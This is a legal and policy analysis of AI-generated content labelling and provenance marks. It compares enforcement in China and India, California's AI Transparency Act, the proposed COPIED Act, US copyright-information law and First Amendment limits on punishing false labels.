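Larger figures from 2026 are less informative about labels. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports the removal of 5.61 million items and action against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The Hong Kong news agency HKCNA (2026) gives these as results of a campaign's second phase, after a first phase that removed over 6 million items and dealt with 26,000 accounts. The campaign also targeted content that was violent, vulgar or harmful to children. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for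 Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) attributes all 98,000 removals to missing labels, but this is another machine-written summary, and the total probably includes other violations.

The label cases the authorities have publicised concern people and companies that failed to add labels. No published case seems to involve anyone who deleted or forged a label or sold a tool for doing so. Yu listed action against such tools among the regulator's plans in February 2026. Failures to add labels are easier to detect, since an inspector only has to use an app and look at the result. Proof that someone deleted a label, as with Sora's logo, may exist only in the records of the company whose tool generated the content.

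Yu offers other evidence that the system works. In its first four months, major AI services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and platforms such as Douyin and Weibo added prominent notices to more than 220 million. Official standards staff surveyed internet users after one month and found that 76.4 percent had clearly noticed more labels and 60 percent thought the labels alerted them effectively. These numbers show that companies complied on a large scale. They do not support Yu's further claim that labelling has left less room for false information, because the survey did not test whether people could tell fake videos from real ones, and the totals do not include the fakes that platforms missed.

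### Two rulings from Beijing

The clearest Chinese ruling on false AI labelling went against a platform. A user named Tang posted about 200 words on the benefits of part-time work and of learning to drive before starting a career. The platform decided that the text was unlabelled AI content, hid it and banned Tang for a day. Tang said no AI was involved and sued.

According to China IP Law Update, the Beijing Internet Court accepted that the platform could police AI content under its published terms, and that users should normally offer some evidence of their own authorship, such as drafts. But Tang had written the post on the spot and could not have had any. Because the platform controlled the detection software and judged its results, it had to explain them, but it failed to. Its human reviewers had looked for strongly human emotion in the text, a test the court found had no scientific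 basis. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation.

The ruling deals sensibly with a problem that also affects seals for human-made books, since honest writers may have no drafts to show. But it rested on breach of contract, so it would not help against someone outside the contract who forged a label. The court published it in September 2025 as a "typical case", which guides other judges but does not bind them.

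In the second case, decided in March 2026, missing labels counted against a user. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) describes AI-generated videos that falsely claimed a livestreaming host who had died had relied on pills and alcohol and had to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued for damage to its reputation. The court ordered an apology and compensation, and noted that the user had neither labelled the videos nor cited sources. The false claims were the main wrong, so the agency would probably have had a strong case even if the user had labelled the videos.

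### Identity and censorship in the Chinese system

Yu says the system should show what content AI generated, who generated it and where it came from. He wants to use the labels against fraud and disinformation, and says they already help courts identify forgeries and shops resist false refund claims. These are ordinary public purposes. The ban on deepfake impersonation also protects private people as well as officials.

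The same trail can lead to people whom the state wants to silence. The embedded label names a company and a reference number, not the user. But Asia Growth Partners notes that the 2022 rules require users to register under their real names. A provider that can match the reference number to an account can therefore identify the user. If someone uses an AI voice to disguise a witness in a video about police abuse, keeping the label could help the police find the user, while deleting it could breach Article 10 if an official considered the deletion malicious. China's rules on AI services already include the identity checks that WITNESS fears.

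The Chinese laws behind the labels also restrict opinions. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the 2023 rules that the CAC cited against ByteDance, requires AI services and their users to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the national image. The 2022 *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* require providers to keep to the "correct political direction". They also forbid anyone to make or spread false news with AI, and allow reposting of AI-made news only from officially recognised sources.

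A government could copy Article 10's ban on forging labels without copying China's rules about political content. But the Chinese enforcement figures combine violations of both. An account penalised in a campaign against "illegal or non-compliant content" may have deceived people with a fake disaster or posted labelled satire of an official. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how a label law would work in a country with stronger protection for speech.

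### India's labels and the bar on removing them

India's electronics and IT ministry announced its amendment on 10 February 2026 and brought it into force ten days later. The rules apply to intermediaries, which are companies that host or carry other people's content. According to *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes*, an analysis by the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates, they cover synthetic audio, pictures and video showing a person or event that people could hardly distinguish from reality. The rules exclude text, as well as subtitles, colour correction and other good-faith edits that don't change the substance.

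The rules forbid some synthetic content even if it is labeled, including intimate images made without consent, forged documents, and deceptive depictions of real people or events. Platforms must use technical measures to block it. All other synthetic content needs a prominent label. An earlier draft would have required the label to fill at least 10 percent of the content, but the ministry dropped that figure. Where technically feasible, the file must also have permanent metadata or another marker that identifies the system used to make or alter it.

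Intermediaries may not enable anyone to remove, alter or suppress these labels and markers. The rule applies to companies, so a person who strips a label with software on their own computer does not directly breach it, but it could have a large effect on platforms. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test discarded the credential from a Sora video, and a platform that discarded India's compulsory markers would arguably be suppressing them.

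India also requires the largest social media companies to ask users whether a file is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools before publication, and label the file if it is. China does not make detection compulsory, because Yu's bureau considered what most platforms could manage. Under India's rule, platforms could catch more files whose labels have been removed, but only as well as the tools work, and NewsGuard found that AI-image detectors make many mistakes.

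### Immunity as the sanction

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, as long as they take the required care. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports that the government told Parliament in July that platforms lose this protection if they break the new rules.

A fake video might show a real shopkeeper confessing to cheating customers. If the platform knows the video is synthetic and leaves it up without a label, the law treats the platform as careless. The shopkeeper can then take legal action against the platform as well as the person who posted the video, which matters a great deal if that person is anonymous. The amount the platform may have to pay rises with the harm, and no official has to set a fine.

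But losing immunity matters little to a platform if nobody has a legal claim over the content. An unlabelled video of an invented flood might mislead thousands of people without giving any of them grounds to sue. The sanction may not work on AI generators either. The government told Parliament that whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary depends on what it does, and a company that is legally responsible for its own output has no immunity to lose.

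Nishith Desai Associates note that the rules do not explain what counts as "knowingly" allowing unlabelled content, or whether an honest failure to detect it counts. The firm expects cautious platforms to label too much, until users stop noticing the labels. A platform risks its immunity if it misses a synthetic video, but the rules set no matching penalty for labelling a real one as AI. A witness could complain about a false label, but the platform would normally have seven days to respond, and by then most of the video's viewers would have seen it. India's rules therefore do little about false AI labelling and may encourage it.

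Users who break the rules can also lose their accounts. Platforms may have to disclose a user's identity to the complainant or the authorities where the law requires it, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a summary on an Indian information portal. This would help the shopkeeper find the forger, but it could also expose someone who mocked a politician, if the authorities treated the joke as a deceptive depiction.

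### Three hours to remove content

The amendment also cut the deadline for platforms to remove unlawful content after a court order or official notice from 36 hours to three. Platforms must act on complaints about nudity or impersonation within two hours. According to the German broadcaster DW, the authorities can demand removal of content that is illegal under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order. The three-hour limit can therefore apply to a genuine recording of a protest as well as to a deepfake.

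Officials argue that 36 hours was too long once a video had gone viral, which is a serious concern for anyone depicted in a fake intimate image. But *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) reports fears that platforms will rely on automated removal and take down satire and political commentary, with little chance for users to object first. The immunity rule adds to the pressure to remove content, because a platform that does so to comply with the rules keeps its protection even if the content turns out to be lawful.

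The government also has enforcement tools. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) names two detection systems, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, and a portal called SAHYOG that centralises removal notices. No platform seems to have publicly lost its immunity over a missing label in the first six months, and the government does not appear to have published figures on forged or stripped labels. The threat alone may have made platforms comply, but an outsider would need to audit their labels to find out.

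Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reports a proposal to make platforms follow the advisories, guidelines and codes of practice of India's IT ministry or risk legal action. The ministry could then presumably decide how large a "prominent" label must be, or what a platform must do to verify a user's declaration, without amending the rules again.

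## The United States: California's law, the COPIED Act and copyright information

California's AI Transparency Act is the most detailed US law on marking AI-generated content, and Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. The Act fines companies for each day of a violation, whereas India threatens platforms with the loss of their immunity. Because the Act regulates companies, if a stranger removes or forges someone's mark, the owner has to rely on federal copyright and impersonation rules written for other purposes.

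### A visible label that lasted two months

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) created the Act. It covered companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. These companies had to put a hidden mark in every image, video or audio file their systems created, and let users add a visible label. The Act does not require marks on text.

Lawmakers later postponed the law's start from January to 2 August 2026. In a guide from that month, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis tells companies to provide both the hidden mark and the visible option. On 30 September, SB 1000 became law and took effect immediately. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), it removed the visible option and the million-user threshold from the law, so a small developer with a public image generator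 now has the same marking duties as Google.

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both bills, argued that visible labels lead people to distrust labelled content and assume unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not they are right. His worry is reasonable, but a hidden mark will have the same effect once a platform turns it into a visible notice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), a staff analysis, lists no opponents and describes the state's plan more crudely than Becker does, as labelling all AI-generated content "fake" and much real content "real".

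According to another law firm's summary, Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a new California law called SB 1050 does require advertisers to give a visible notice when an advertisement prominently features a realistic AI-generated performer.

### What the hidden mark contains

The hidden mark must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It does not have to name the user. It must also work with widely recognised industry standards. Content Credentials presumably meet this requirement, although the Act doesn't name them.

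Companies need not mark content if AI has made only the minor changes listed in the Act, such as cropping, sharpening, resizing and adjusting colour. Erasing a paper cup from the rally photograph is not on the list, so an AI editing tool would have to record that it altered the picture. The European Commission would probably not require a mark for the same edit. California's list is easier to apply, but it puts AI marks on more photographs that aren't misleading.

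The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", to the extent technically feasible. This requires companies to make the mark durable but doesn't forbid anyone from removing or tampering with it, so a customer who strips it from a generated video doesn't violate the Act.

Removing the user threshold may still bring some of the websites that erased Sora's logo under the Act. A site that runs its own generative AI to fill the space where the logo was is altering the video with AI, so it must add a hidden mark of its own. Failing to do so would break the law, even though erasing the logo is lawful under the Act. The requirement would not apply to a site that only crops the picture.

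### The free checking tool

Each company must also give the public a free tool for checking whether its system made or altered a file. Users can upload the file or paste a link, and other software must be able to call the tool directly. The company may restrict access to prevent misuse or protect its system, and it may send users to another party's tool that meets the same rules. SB 1000 changed the tool's name from "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because software that looks for a company's own marks can't determine whether its system made a file once those marks are gone.

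The tool must not reveal personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. The company may not use or keep personal information from the check beyond what the Act strictly requires. These limits should reassure an investigator who is afraid to upload a witness's video, though the company still receives the file.

In August 2026, the month this duty began, Indicator found public detectors for only six of thirteen companies. Some of the other seven may have had too few users for the Act to cover them at the time, but that exemption no longer applies to them.

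### Licensees who switch off the marking

Suppose a company licenses a video generator, builds an app on it, and disables the hidden mark because its customers dislike it. Under the original Act, the generator's maker had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering this. SB 1000 offers a second chance:

1. Within 72 hours of the discovery, the maker must either end the licensee's right to use the system or notify it of the breach.
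2. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore the marking or stop using the system, and to report which it has done.
3. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it did neither, the maker must tell California's Attorney General.

These duties begin only when the maker knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking, and the Act expressly exempts makers from monitoring or investigating. A maker that never checks therefore faces little risk of liability. The rule will work best where a competitor or journalist complains to the maker, because the maker can then no longer deny knowing. It will do little about an anonymous person who downloads a model and removes the marking code.

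The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) tries to address that problem by regulating the websites where people download models. From 1 January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required marks, though sites outside California's reach could still do so.

### Platforms and cameras

The same 2025 law, AB 853, extended the Act to large online platforms from January 2027 and to makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders from January 2028. A large platform is a social network, file-sharing service, search engine or mass-messaging service with more than two million monthly users.

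A second bill from September 2026, described in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), rewrote the platforms' duties before they took effect. A platform must check the content it distributes for provenance data, clearly show whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated or as captured by a camera, and let users inspect the data. It may not knowingly remove a digital signature or data about the system or device if keeping them is technically feasible.

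From January, a large platform will break California's law if it knows its upload system discards credentials, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A newspaper that strips credentials from its own photographs to protect a source won't break the law, because it isn't a large platform. Limiting the rule to large platforms lets California cover those that don't intend to deceive without also penalizing careful newsrooms.

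But platforms may ignore marks that don't follow widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, so they might not read a proprietary watermark. This exception gives AI companies a reason to use a common format and gives private standards bodies such as C2PA considerable influence over what the law protects.

Platforms need not keep or display personal information, but this exemption applies to their duties to detect and show data, not to the ban on stripping it. The ban covers digital signatures, which the Act defines as identifying the "user or entity" behind the signed information. In WITNESS's example, a filmmaker's software attached her name to her footage. If her own signature is in the file, a platform that removes it to protect her could arguably be breaking the law.

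Copyright owners had another objection to the platforms' duties. AB 853 let platforms satisfy the inspection rule by allowing users to download content along with its provenance data, which owners feared would lead to piracy. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), committee staff proposed offering only the data for download. The final law does this and requires a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content, which should also make it harder to move a genuine credential onto a fake.

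Camera makers must ensure that new devices, by default, embed the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the date and time in their files, as far as this is technically feasible and fits the standards. An industry coalition led by TechNet (2025) called this commercially impractical, especially for equipment sold to businesses, and said it would raise costs with little demonstrated benefit. The exception for technical feasibility answers part of this objection. The law does not address what happened to Nikon, whose camera signed false records, because it sets no deadline for revoking a certificate and does not require anyone to warn people who rely on one.

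### Five thousand dollars a day

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day that an AI company, platform or camera maker breaks the law counts as a separate violation. An earlier draft of AB 2713 would have raised the penalty to $5,500. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue and, if they win, recover legal costs. The Act does not give photographers or viewers a right to sue.

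If a court counted one violation a day, a platform that discarded credentials for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million. The daily penalty could ruin a small developer, but Meta took in $1.8 million about every four minutes in the first quarter of 2026. A city attorney might argue that each stripped file is a separate violation, which would make the penalty serious for large platforms too, but the law's text doesn't clearly support that reading.

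Systems that mainly serve as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until 2029. A company that falsely claims this status can owe $50,000 a day, the Act's largest penalty.

As of early December 2026, AI companies' duties are in force and platforms' duties take effect in a few weeks. No penalties under the Act or lawsuits seeking to overturn it appear to have become public. SB 1000 ended any case that relied only on a rule it had deleted, such as the duty to offer a visible label. By contrast, courts have blocked two California laws on election deepfakes. Those laws restricted what people could publish, which raises sharper free-speech problems than requiring a company to mark its own output.

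### The COPIED Act

The Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act (COPIED Act), a bill in Congress, would make it unlawful to knowingly remove, alter, tamper with or disable provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive act, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1396*, an unofficial summary. It would therefore cover a dealer who strips the AI record from a generated picture to sell it as a wartime photograph, but not an archivist whose software drops a credential.

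The bill would also direct federal standards officials to develop guidelines for watermarks and provenance information. Two years after enactment, companies that sell tools for making synthetic content would have to let users attach this information and take reasonable steps to keep it from being easily removed. Setting standards before imposing duties would partly address TechNet's complaint about California, where lawmakers kept adding duties before the original ones had taken effect.

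The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties could enforce the bill, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. Remedies would include injunctions, damages and legal fees. The 2024 version had an exception for some security research, according to The Verge Today. That would matter to researchers such as Golaszewski's team, who could also argue that they deceived nobody.

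Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich sponsor the bipartisan bill. Much of the disagreement is about another provision, which would stop AI companies from training on copyrighted content with provenance information unless the owner consents. *Senators Propose COPIED Act* (2024), a post on the AI copyright site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, objects that the provision has no exception for fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A photographer could bar AI companies from training on an ordinary picture just by attaching a credential. That would encourage people to use credentials, but it would also make a record of origin into a new kind of property right.

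According to the same post, the 2024 bill covers only copyrighted content. If that limit applied to the ban on removing provenance information, the ban would exclude fully AI-generated content, which matters most here, because a US appeals court held in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. LegisLetter's summary suggests a broader scope, since it describes duties for toolmakers that extend to synthetic content. Congress could resolve the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

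The senators reintroduced the bill on 9 April 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee. PolicySoup's *S. 1396 (119th) Bill Overview* showed it still there in June 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, a newer federal proposal whose text is on Senator John Curtis's website, resembles California's platform rules. It would require platforms to identify AI-generated content that has a machine-readable mark, and forbid them to remove the mark, including when somebody shares the content to another platform. In every system so far, one careless site can remove the information that other sites rely on, and the ban on removal would address this weakness.

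### Copyright management information

Section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which Congress enacted in 1998, makes it unlawful to remove or falsify one kind of provenance record, called copyright management information. This includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, the terms for using it, and numbers or links that lead to these details.

A provenance credential qualifies if it accompanies a copy of a copyrighted work and contains such information. The credential on AFP's rally photograph would qualify if it named the agency or photographer. A credential that gave only the camera model and exposure time probably would not, and neither would one that said only "AI-generated", because that describes how the picture was made, not who owns it. A credential can therefore have protection for the photographer's name but not for its record of AI editing.

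The section has separate rules for false information and for removal:

| | False information | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Supplies or distributes false copyright information | Removes or alters the information without authority, or distributes it or the work knowing that somebody has |
| First mental requirement | Knows that the information is false | Acts intentionally when removing it, or knows of the removal when distributing |
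| Second mental requirement | Intends to cause, help or hide copyright infringement | Knows, or in a civil case has reasonable grounds to know, that this will cause, help or hide infringement |

Lawyers call this a double intent requirement because proving a deliberate act isn't enough. In C2PA's example, a man replaces Alice's credential with his own and passes her film off as new. His conduct could fall under both rules, because he removed her name and added a false one to hide his copying.

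Platforms are much harder to sue. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose property-listing software removed the metadata from their pictures. A federal appeals court ruled against them because they had not shown that the company knew, or had reason to know, that this would lead to infringement. A social network that removed credentials could use the same defense. California's platform rule requires no proof about infringement, so it fills a gap in federal law.

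Removing copyright information is unlawful only without the copyright owner's authority. AFP may remove it from its own photographs, and the documentary filmmaker may delete her own name, without giving a reason. This rule handles the privacy problem better than a general ban would, but it cannot be copied directly for AI labels, because the owner or maker of a fake often has the strongest motive to remove its label.

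Successful plaintiffs can choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, without proving how much they lost. A court may reduce the award if the offender had no reason to know the act was unlawful. The total also depends on how courts count violations. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a photographer said the agency had distributed her picture of smoke from one of the 11 September crashes without her copyright notice. The court treated the distribution to the agency's many subscribers as one violation. Wilful violations for financial gain are also crimes, with up to five years in prison for a first offence.

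### Copyright information in AI cases

Recent lawsuits have mostly been about removing this information from training data, not from pictures that people share. In *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), two news publishers said that OpenAI had stripped authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before training on them. A judge dismissed the case because the publishers had not shown that the removal itself caused them concrete harm.

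Jed Rakoff, the judge in the Red Cross emblem dispute, reached a different result in *The Intercept Media v. OpenAI* (2025). He let a removal claim against OpenAI proceed and accepted that the alleged injury was enough to sue. The disagreement matters to photographers because someone may strip a credential long before anyone misuses the picture, and under the stricter view the picture's owner could not sue until that misuse occurred.

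In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), authors complained that Meta had removed copyright information from their books. The judge had already decided that Meta's training was fair use, so he found that the removal could not have concealed infringement. Someone who strips a credential from a photograph to criticise the image could use the same defence.

Courts also disagree about whether the copy must be identical to the original. In *Doe v. GitHub* (2024), programmers said an AI coding tool reproduced their code without its licence notices, and the judge dismissed their removal claim because the output was not identical. Other courts have rejected this requirement. If it applied to pictures, a thief who removed a picture's credential and also changed the background might escape liability.

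Courts have issued fewer AI rulings on false copyright information. In 2023 Getty Images, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of making an image generator that produced distorted versions of Getty's watermark. A Getty mark on a synthetic picture looks like forgery, but the section's second intent requirement remains an obstacle. The model itself has no intent, so Getty would need to prove what Stability AI knew and intended.

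### Fake seals and the FTC's impersonation rule

The FTC's rule on impersonating governments and businesses, in force since April 2024, doesn't depend on copyright. It forbids people to pose as a government body or business, or to misrepresent that one has endorsed them or is affiliated with them. The falsehood must be material, meaning likely to affect people's decisions, and the conduct must affect commerce. A non-profit can count as a business.

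Someone who puts a government agency's seal on an AI-generated video to sell a bogus investment would break the rule. A dealer who adds a false "verified by AFP" seal to a print probably would too. A copied "cr" icon is a harder case. It might suggest that a C2PA member has checked the picture, but many viewers would not connect it with any particular organisation.

Under the impersonation rule, the FTC can seek refunds and civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Only the FTC can enforce the rule, so AFP could not sue under it, though it could bring a trademark claim. Federal counterfeiting law could add prison terms if the seal were a registered certification mark. The impersonation rule would not cover an invented badge that imitates no organisation, such as "Human Truth Verified", although the FTC might still treat it as ordinary deception if a trader used it to sell something.

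### A real video with a false AI label

All of these laws reach some misuse of marks and leave a closely related misuse alone:

| Law | A misuse it reaches | A misuse it misses |
|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | From 2027, a platform knowingly strips the credentials from users' videos | A user strips the hidden mark from a fake before posting it |
| COPIED Act, if Congress passes it | A seller strips an AI record to pass off a generated product photograph as real | Someone strips it as a private joke, with nothing to sell |
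| Section 1202 | A thief replaces a photographer's name with another | Someone strips "AI-generated" from a wholly synthetic video of a flood |
| FTC impersonation rule | A fraudster uses a fake official seal to sell investments | An anonymous account uses the same seal in political propaganda |

False AI labelling is the hardest misuse for any of these measures to address. Suppose a witness films police violence on a phone that adds no credential, and somebody reposts the video with a forged AI mark. The COPIED Act bans tampering with provenance information, but the original video had none. The ban also applies only if the forger acts in furtherance of an unfair or deceptive act, which is hard to show when an anonymous account sells nothing.

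Section 1202 would help the witness if the forger replaced her name with someone else's to hide the copying, but not if the forger left her name alone and added "AI-generated", which isn't copyright information. If the forger used Google's or OpenAI's logo, that might falsely suggest a link with the company, but the FTC rule still requires an effect on commerce. The witness might sue for defamation if the label implied that she had invented the event and she could identify the forger.

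California's Act could make the witness's position worse. The Assembly committee's staff describe how someone can feed a real image into an AI system and get back the same image with an AI watermark. The Act doesn't punish the person who does this. From January 2027, a large platform that finds a recognised AI record in the witness's video must show viewers the information in that record, even though the event was real. The platform rules include no procedure for her to contest the notice.

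## False medals and the Olympic name: free-speech limits on protecting a sign

To help the witness, a legislature could make it an offence to put an AI label on real footage. But in the United States, the First Amendment protects freedom of speech, including much false speech. The Supreme Court let Congress give one organisation control of the word "Olympic", even against people who mislead nobody. Twenty-five years later, it ruled that Congress could not make it a crime simply to lie about winning a military medal. The two rulings give a fair idea of which offences for misusing AI marks American courts would uphold.

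### The Gay Olympic Games

Thomas Waddell, a doctor who had come sixth in the decathlon at the 1968 Olympics, wanted to hold an athletic competition in San Francisco that would challenge stereotypes about gay people. As Boden recounts in *The dissent that believed the Olympics belong to everyone*, he asked the US Olympic Committee for permission to use the word "Olympic", and it refused. He called the event the Gay Olympic Games anyway, and his non-profit organisation put the name on T-shirts, buttons and bumper stickers to help pay for it. The Committee sued in August 1982, just before the games were due to start, and a court ordered the organisers to stop using "Olympic". They held the competition as the Gay Games, with 1,300 participants from 12 countries.

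The Committee relied on the Amateur Sports Act of 1978, which let it sue anyone who used "Olympic" without its consent to sell something or to promote a theatrical or athletic event. The organisers argued that the Act covered only uses that might confuse people. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *San Francisco Arts & Athletics, Inc. v. United States Olympic Committee* (1987). Unauthorised use had been a crime since 1950, whether or not it confused anyone. In 1978 Congress replaced the criminal penalty with a right to sue because prosecutors had to prove criminal intent, which a House committee considered unworkable. Lawmakers considering prison terms for misuse of an AI icon could face the same difficulty if the offence required intent.

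By seven votes to two, the Court held that the Act did not violate the First Amendment. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that the Committee and its international counterpart had used the word since the modern Games began in 1896, so Congress could treat the word's commercial value as something they had earned. Waddell's group could still express its message, since it had held the same event under another name. Powell therefore treated the effect on speech as incidental to the Act's main purpose of encouraging the Committee's work. Such a law is valid if it restricts speech no more than necessary to further a substantial government interest. Powell thought the Committee didn't need to prove confusion, because most commercial uses of the word would probably confuse people and the rest could still make the word less distinctive.

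Powell's reasoning mainly concerned selling and promotion. He mentioned an earlier ruling in favour of protesters who had put the Olympic rings and torch on a poster against turning the Lake Placid Olympic village into a prison. He also listed the Red Cross law, 18 U.S.C. 706, and the law protecting Smokey Bear among similar statutes, but the Court did not rule on their validity.

Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought the Act gave the Committee far too much power over non-commercial speech. He argued that ordinary trademark law would have protected the Committee against confusing uses, and that the Committee had offered no evidence that non-confusing uses hurt it. He also objected that the Act set no standards for deciding who could use the word. More than 200 businesses and organisations in the Los Angeles and Manhattan telephone directories had names beginning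 with "Olympic".

Waddell's group also complained that the Committee enforced its rights selectively. The Committee had permitted the Special Olympics and, according to Boden, had not sued over the Crab Cooking Olympics. The justices held, five to four, that the Committee was a private body, so the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment did not bind it. If Congress gave C2PA exclusive control of the "cr" icon, C2PA could probably refuse a newspaper because of its politics without violating the Constitution. Such a law would therefore need its own rule against discrimination, as American law has for certification marks.

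### A lie at a water board meeting

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water district board, falsely introduced himself as a retired marine and a recipient of the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, punishable by up to a year in prison if the decoration was the Medal of Honor. Congress had found that such claims damaged the medals' reputation and meaning.

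In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the Stolen Valor Act violated the First Amendment, but they split between two opinions with different reasoning, and neither had a majority.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four of them. Governments may punish speech for its content only in a few traditional categories, such as fraud and defamation, and he found no general category for lies. Outside those categories, he required the government to show four things:

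- It has a compelling interest.
- The restriction is actually necessary to serve that interest.
- The restriction has a direct causal link to the injury it is meant to prevent.
- No less restrictive measure would work.

Kennedy accepted that protecting the medals was a compelling interest, but he found that the government had not shown that lies like Alvarez's reduced public respect for them. People had already exposed Alvarez without help from a prosecutor. The press reported the lie, people mocked him online, and a fellow board member called for his resignation. The government could also publish a database of genuine recipients.

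Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied a less demanding test. He weighed the harm to speech against the law's purpose and asked whether a narrower law would do, reasoning that knowing lies about easily checked facts contribute little to public debate. He observed that most laws against lying require more than a lie. Fraud generally requires a victim who relied on the lie and suffered a loss. Trademark law, which he considered perhaps the closest analogy to the medal law, typically requires likely confusion. But the Stolen Valor Act applied even to boasting in a bar, and officials could use it selectively against unpopular people, such as a pacifist who falsely claimed to be a war hero. Breyer suggested that Congress could punish only lies that cause specific harm or are told where harm is likely, and that the government could publish a register of awards.

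Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by two other justices. He thought that these lies had no value and that the Act did not endanger truthful speech. He noted that Alvarez's lawyer could not name any true statement that the Act might discourage.

A year later, the U.S. Congress rewrote the offence in the *Stolen Valor Act of 2013* (2013), which makes it a crime to fraudulently claim certain decorations "with intent to obtain money, property, or other tangible benefit". Alvarez would probably not have been guilty under the new law, since he seems to have wanted only respect. Congress also deleted "wears" from a separate ban on unauthorised medals. But the U.S. Code still prohibits making or selling medals or imitations without authorisation, so the government continues to control the supply.

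Middough (2017) complains in *Stolen Valor; Stolen Voices* that the 2013 law protects money, when the original aim was to protect the medals' honour. He also doubts that ordinary people know enough about the armed forces to expose impostors. That doubt applies even more strongly to AI marks, since few viewers could tell whether a "cr" icon or a Sora cloud on a video was genuine.

### Wearing a medal without a word

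Elven Swisher, a former marine from Idaho, wore a Purple Heart and other medals he had not earned. He was convicted under the old ban on wearing unearned medals. In 2016 the federal appeals court for the western states reversed the conviction by eight votes to three. The First Amendment Coalition quotes Judge Sandra Ikuta's reasoning that "wearing a medal has no purpose other than to communicate a message." On this view, a law against displaying a sign falsely punishes people for lying.

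Law professor Tushnet (2016) describes how the judges disagreed in *United States v. Swisher*. The dissenters thought a visible medal convinced people more than a spoken claim did, and that unearned medals made people less likely to believe those who had earned theirs. They argued that a medal would lose its purpose if people had to check a database to verify it. The majority answered that anyone can buy a medal, so wearing one proves very little. The dissenters also warned that the ruling threatened other laws, including the ban on wearing the red cross to pose as a member or agent of the Red Cross.

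Their warning may be exaggerated, because posing as a Red Cross agent resembles the impersonation offences that the majority accepted. The other offence in 18 U.S.C. 706 doesn't require fraud, and it looks more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge if a prosecutor used it against a private person who displayed the emblem without trying to sell anything. Another federal appeals court had upheld the ban on wearing unearned medals, as Middough notes. But Congress had already repealed that ban, so courts have had little reason to settle the disagreement.

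### An offence of showing an AI label without authority

Congress could copy the Geneva Convention and prohibit anyone from showing a chosen AI icon without permission, whatever their purpose. The Olympic ruling would support such a ban for advertising, software and cameras, especially if the icon was distinctive and its owner had built up its reputation, as C2PA could argue for the "cr" icon.

The letters "AI" would be harder to reserve. Powell expressly left open whether Congress could ever give a private body exclusive use of a generic word, and the European icon consists of little more than those letters. The ban would also punish people for honestly labelling their own work. In the Olympic case, the Committee's lawyer conceded that a cereal company could not say on the box that its product had helped an athlete win three Olympic medals. Boden reports no exception for true claims.

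Non-commercial jokes would be the hardest to prohibit. A cartoonist might paste a fake "cr" icon onto a painting of a unicorn to mock the idea of verified images. She deceives nobody and sells nothing, so neither the Olympic ruling nor Breyer's approach gives much reason to punish her. Any American version of the emblem rule would probably have to cover only commercial use, which would exclude most of the anonymous accounts that spread fakes.

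### An offence of marking real footage as AI-generated

Someone who knowingly adds an AI mark to a witness's genuine video lies about a fact, as Alvarez did. However, Alvarez's boast harmed nobody in particular, whereas the false mark damages the witness's evidence and perhaps her reputation. Breyer's opinion is more favourable to laws that protect identifiable victims, so an offence limited to lies that harm the person who made or appears in the footage would have a reasonable chance of being upheld.

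Truthful replies, Kennedy's preferred remedy, also work less well for the witness. Reporters could look up the names of Medal of Honor recipients, but nobody keeps a register of genuine phone videos. If her phone had attached a credential, she could point to it, and the government would find it harder to argue that it needed to punish the liar. Kennedy also pointed out that prosecutors will struggle to prove lies that nobody can check. In the witness's case, a prosecutor would need something like the original file from her phone, plus evidence that the accused knew the video was real.

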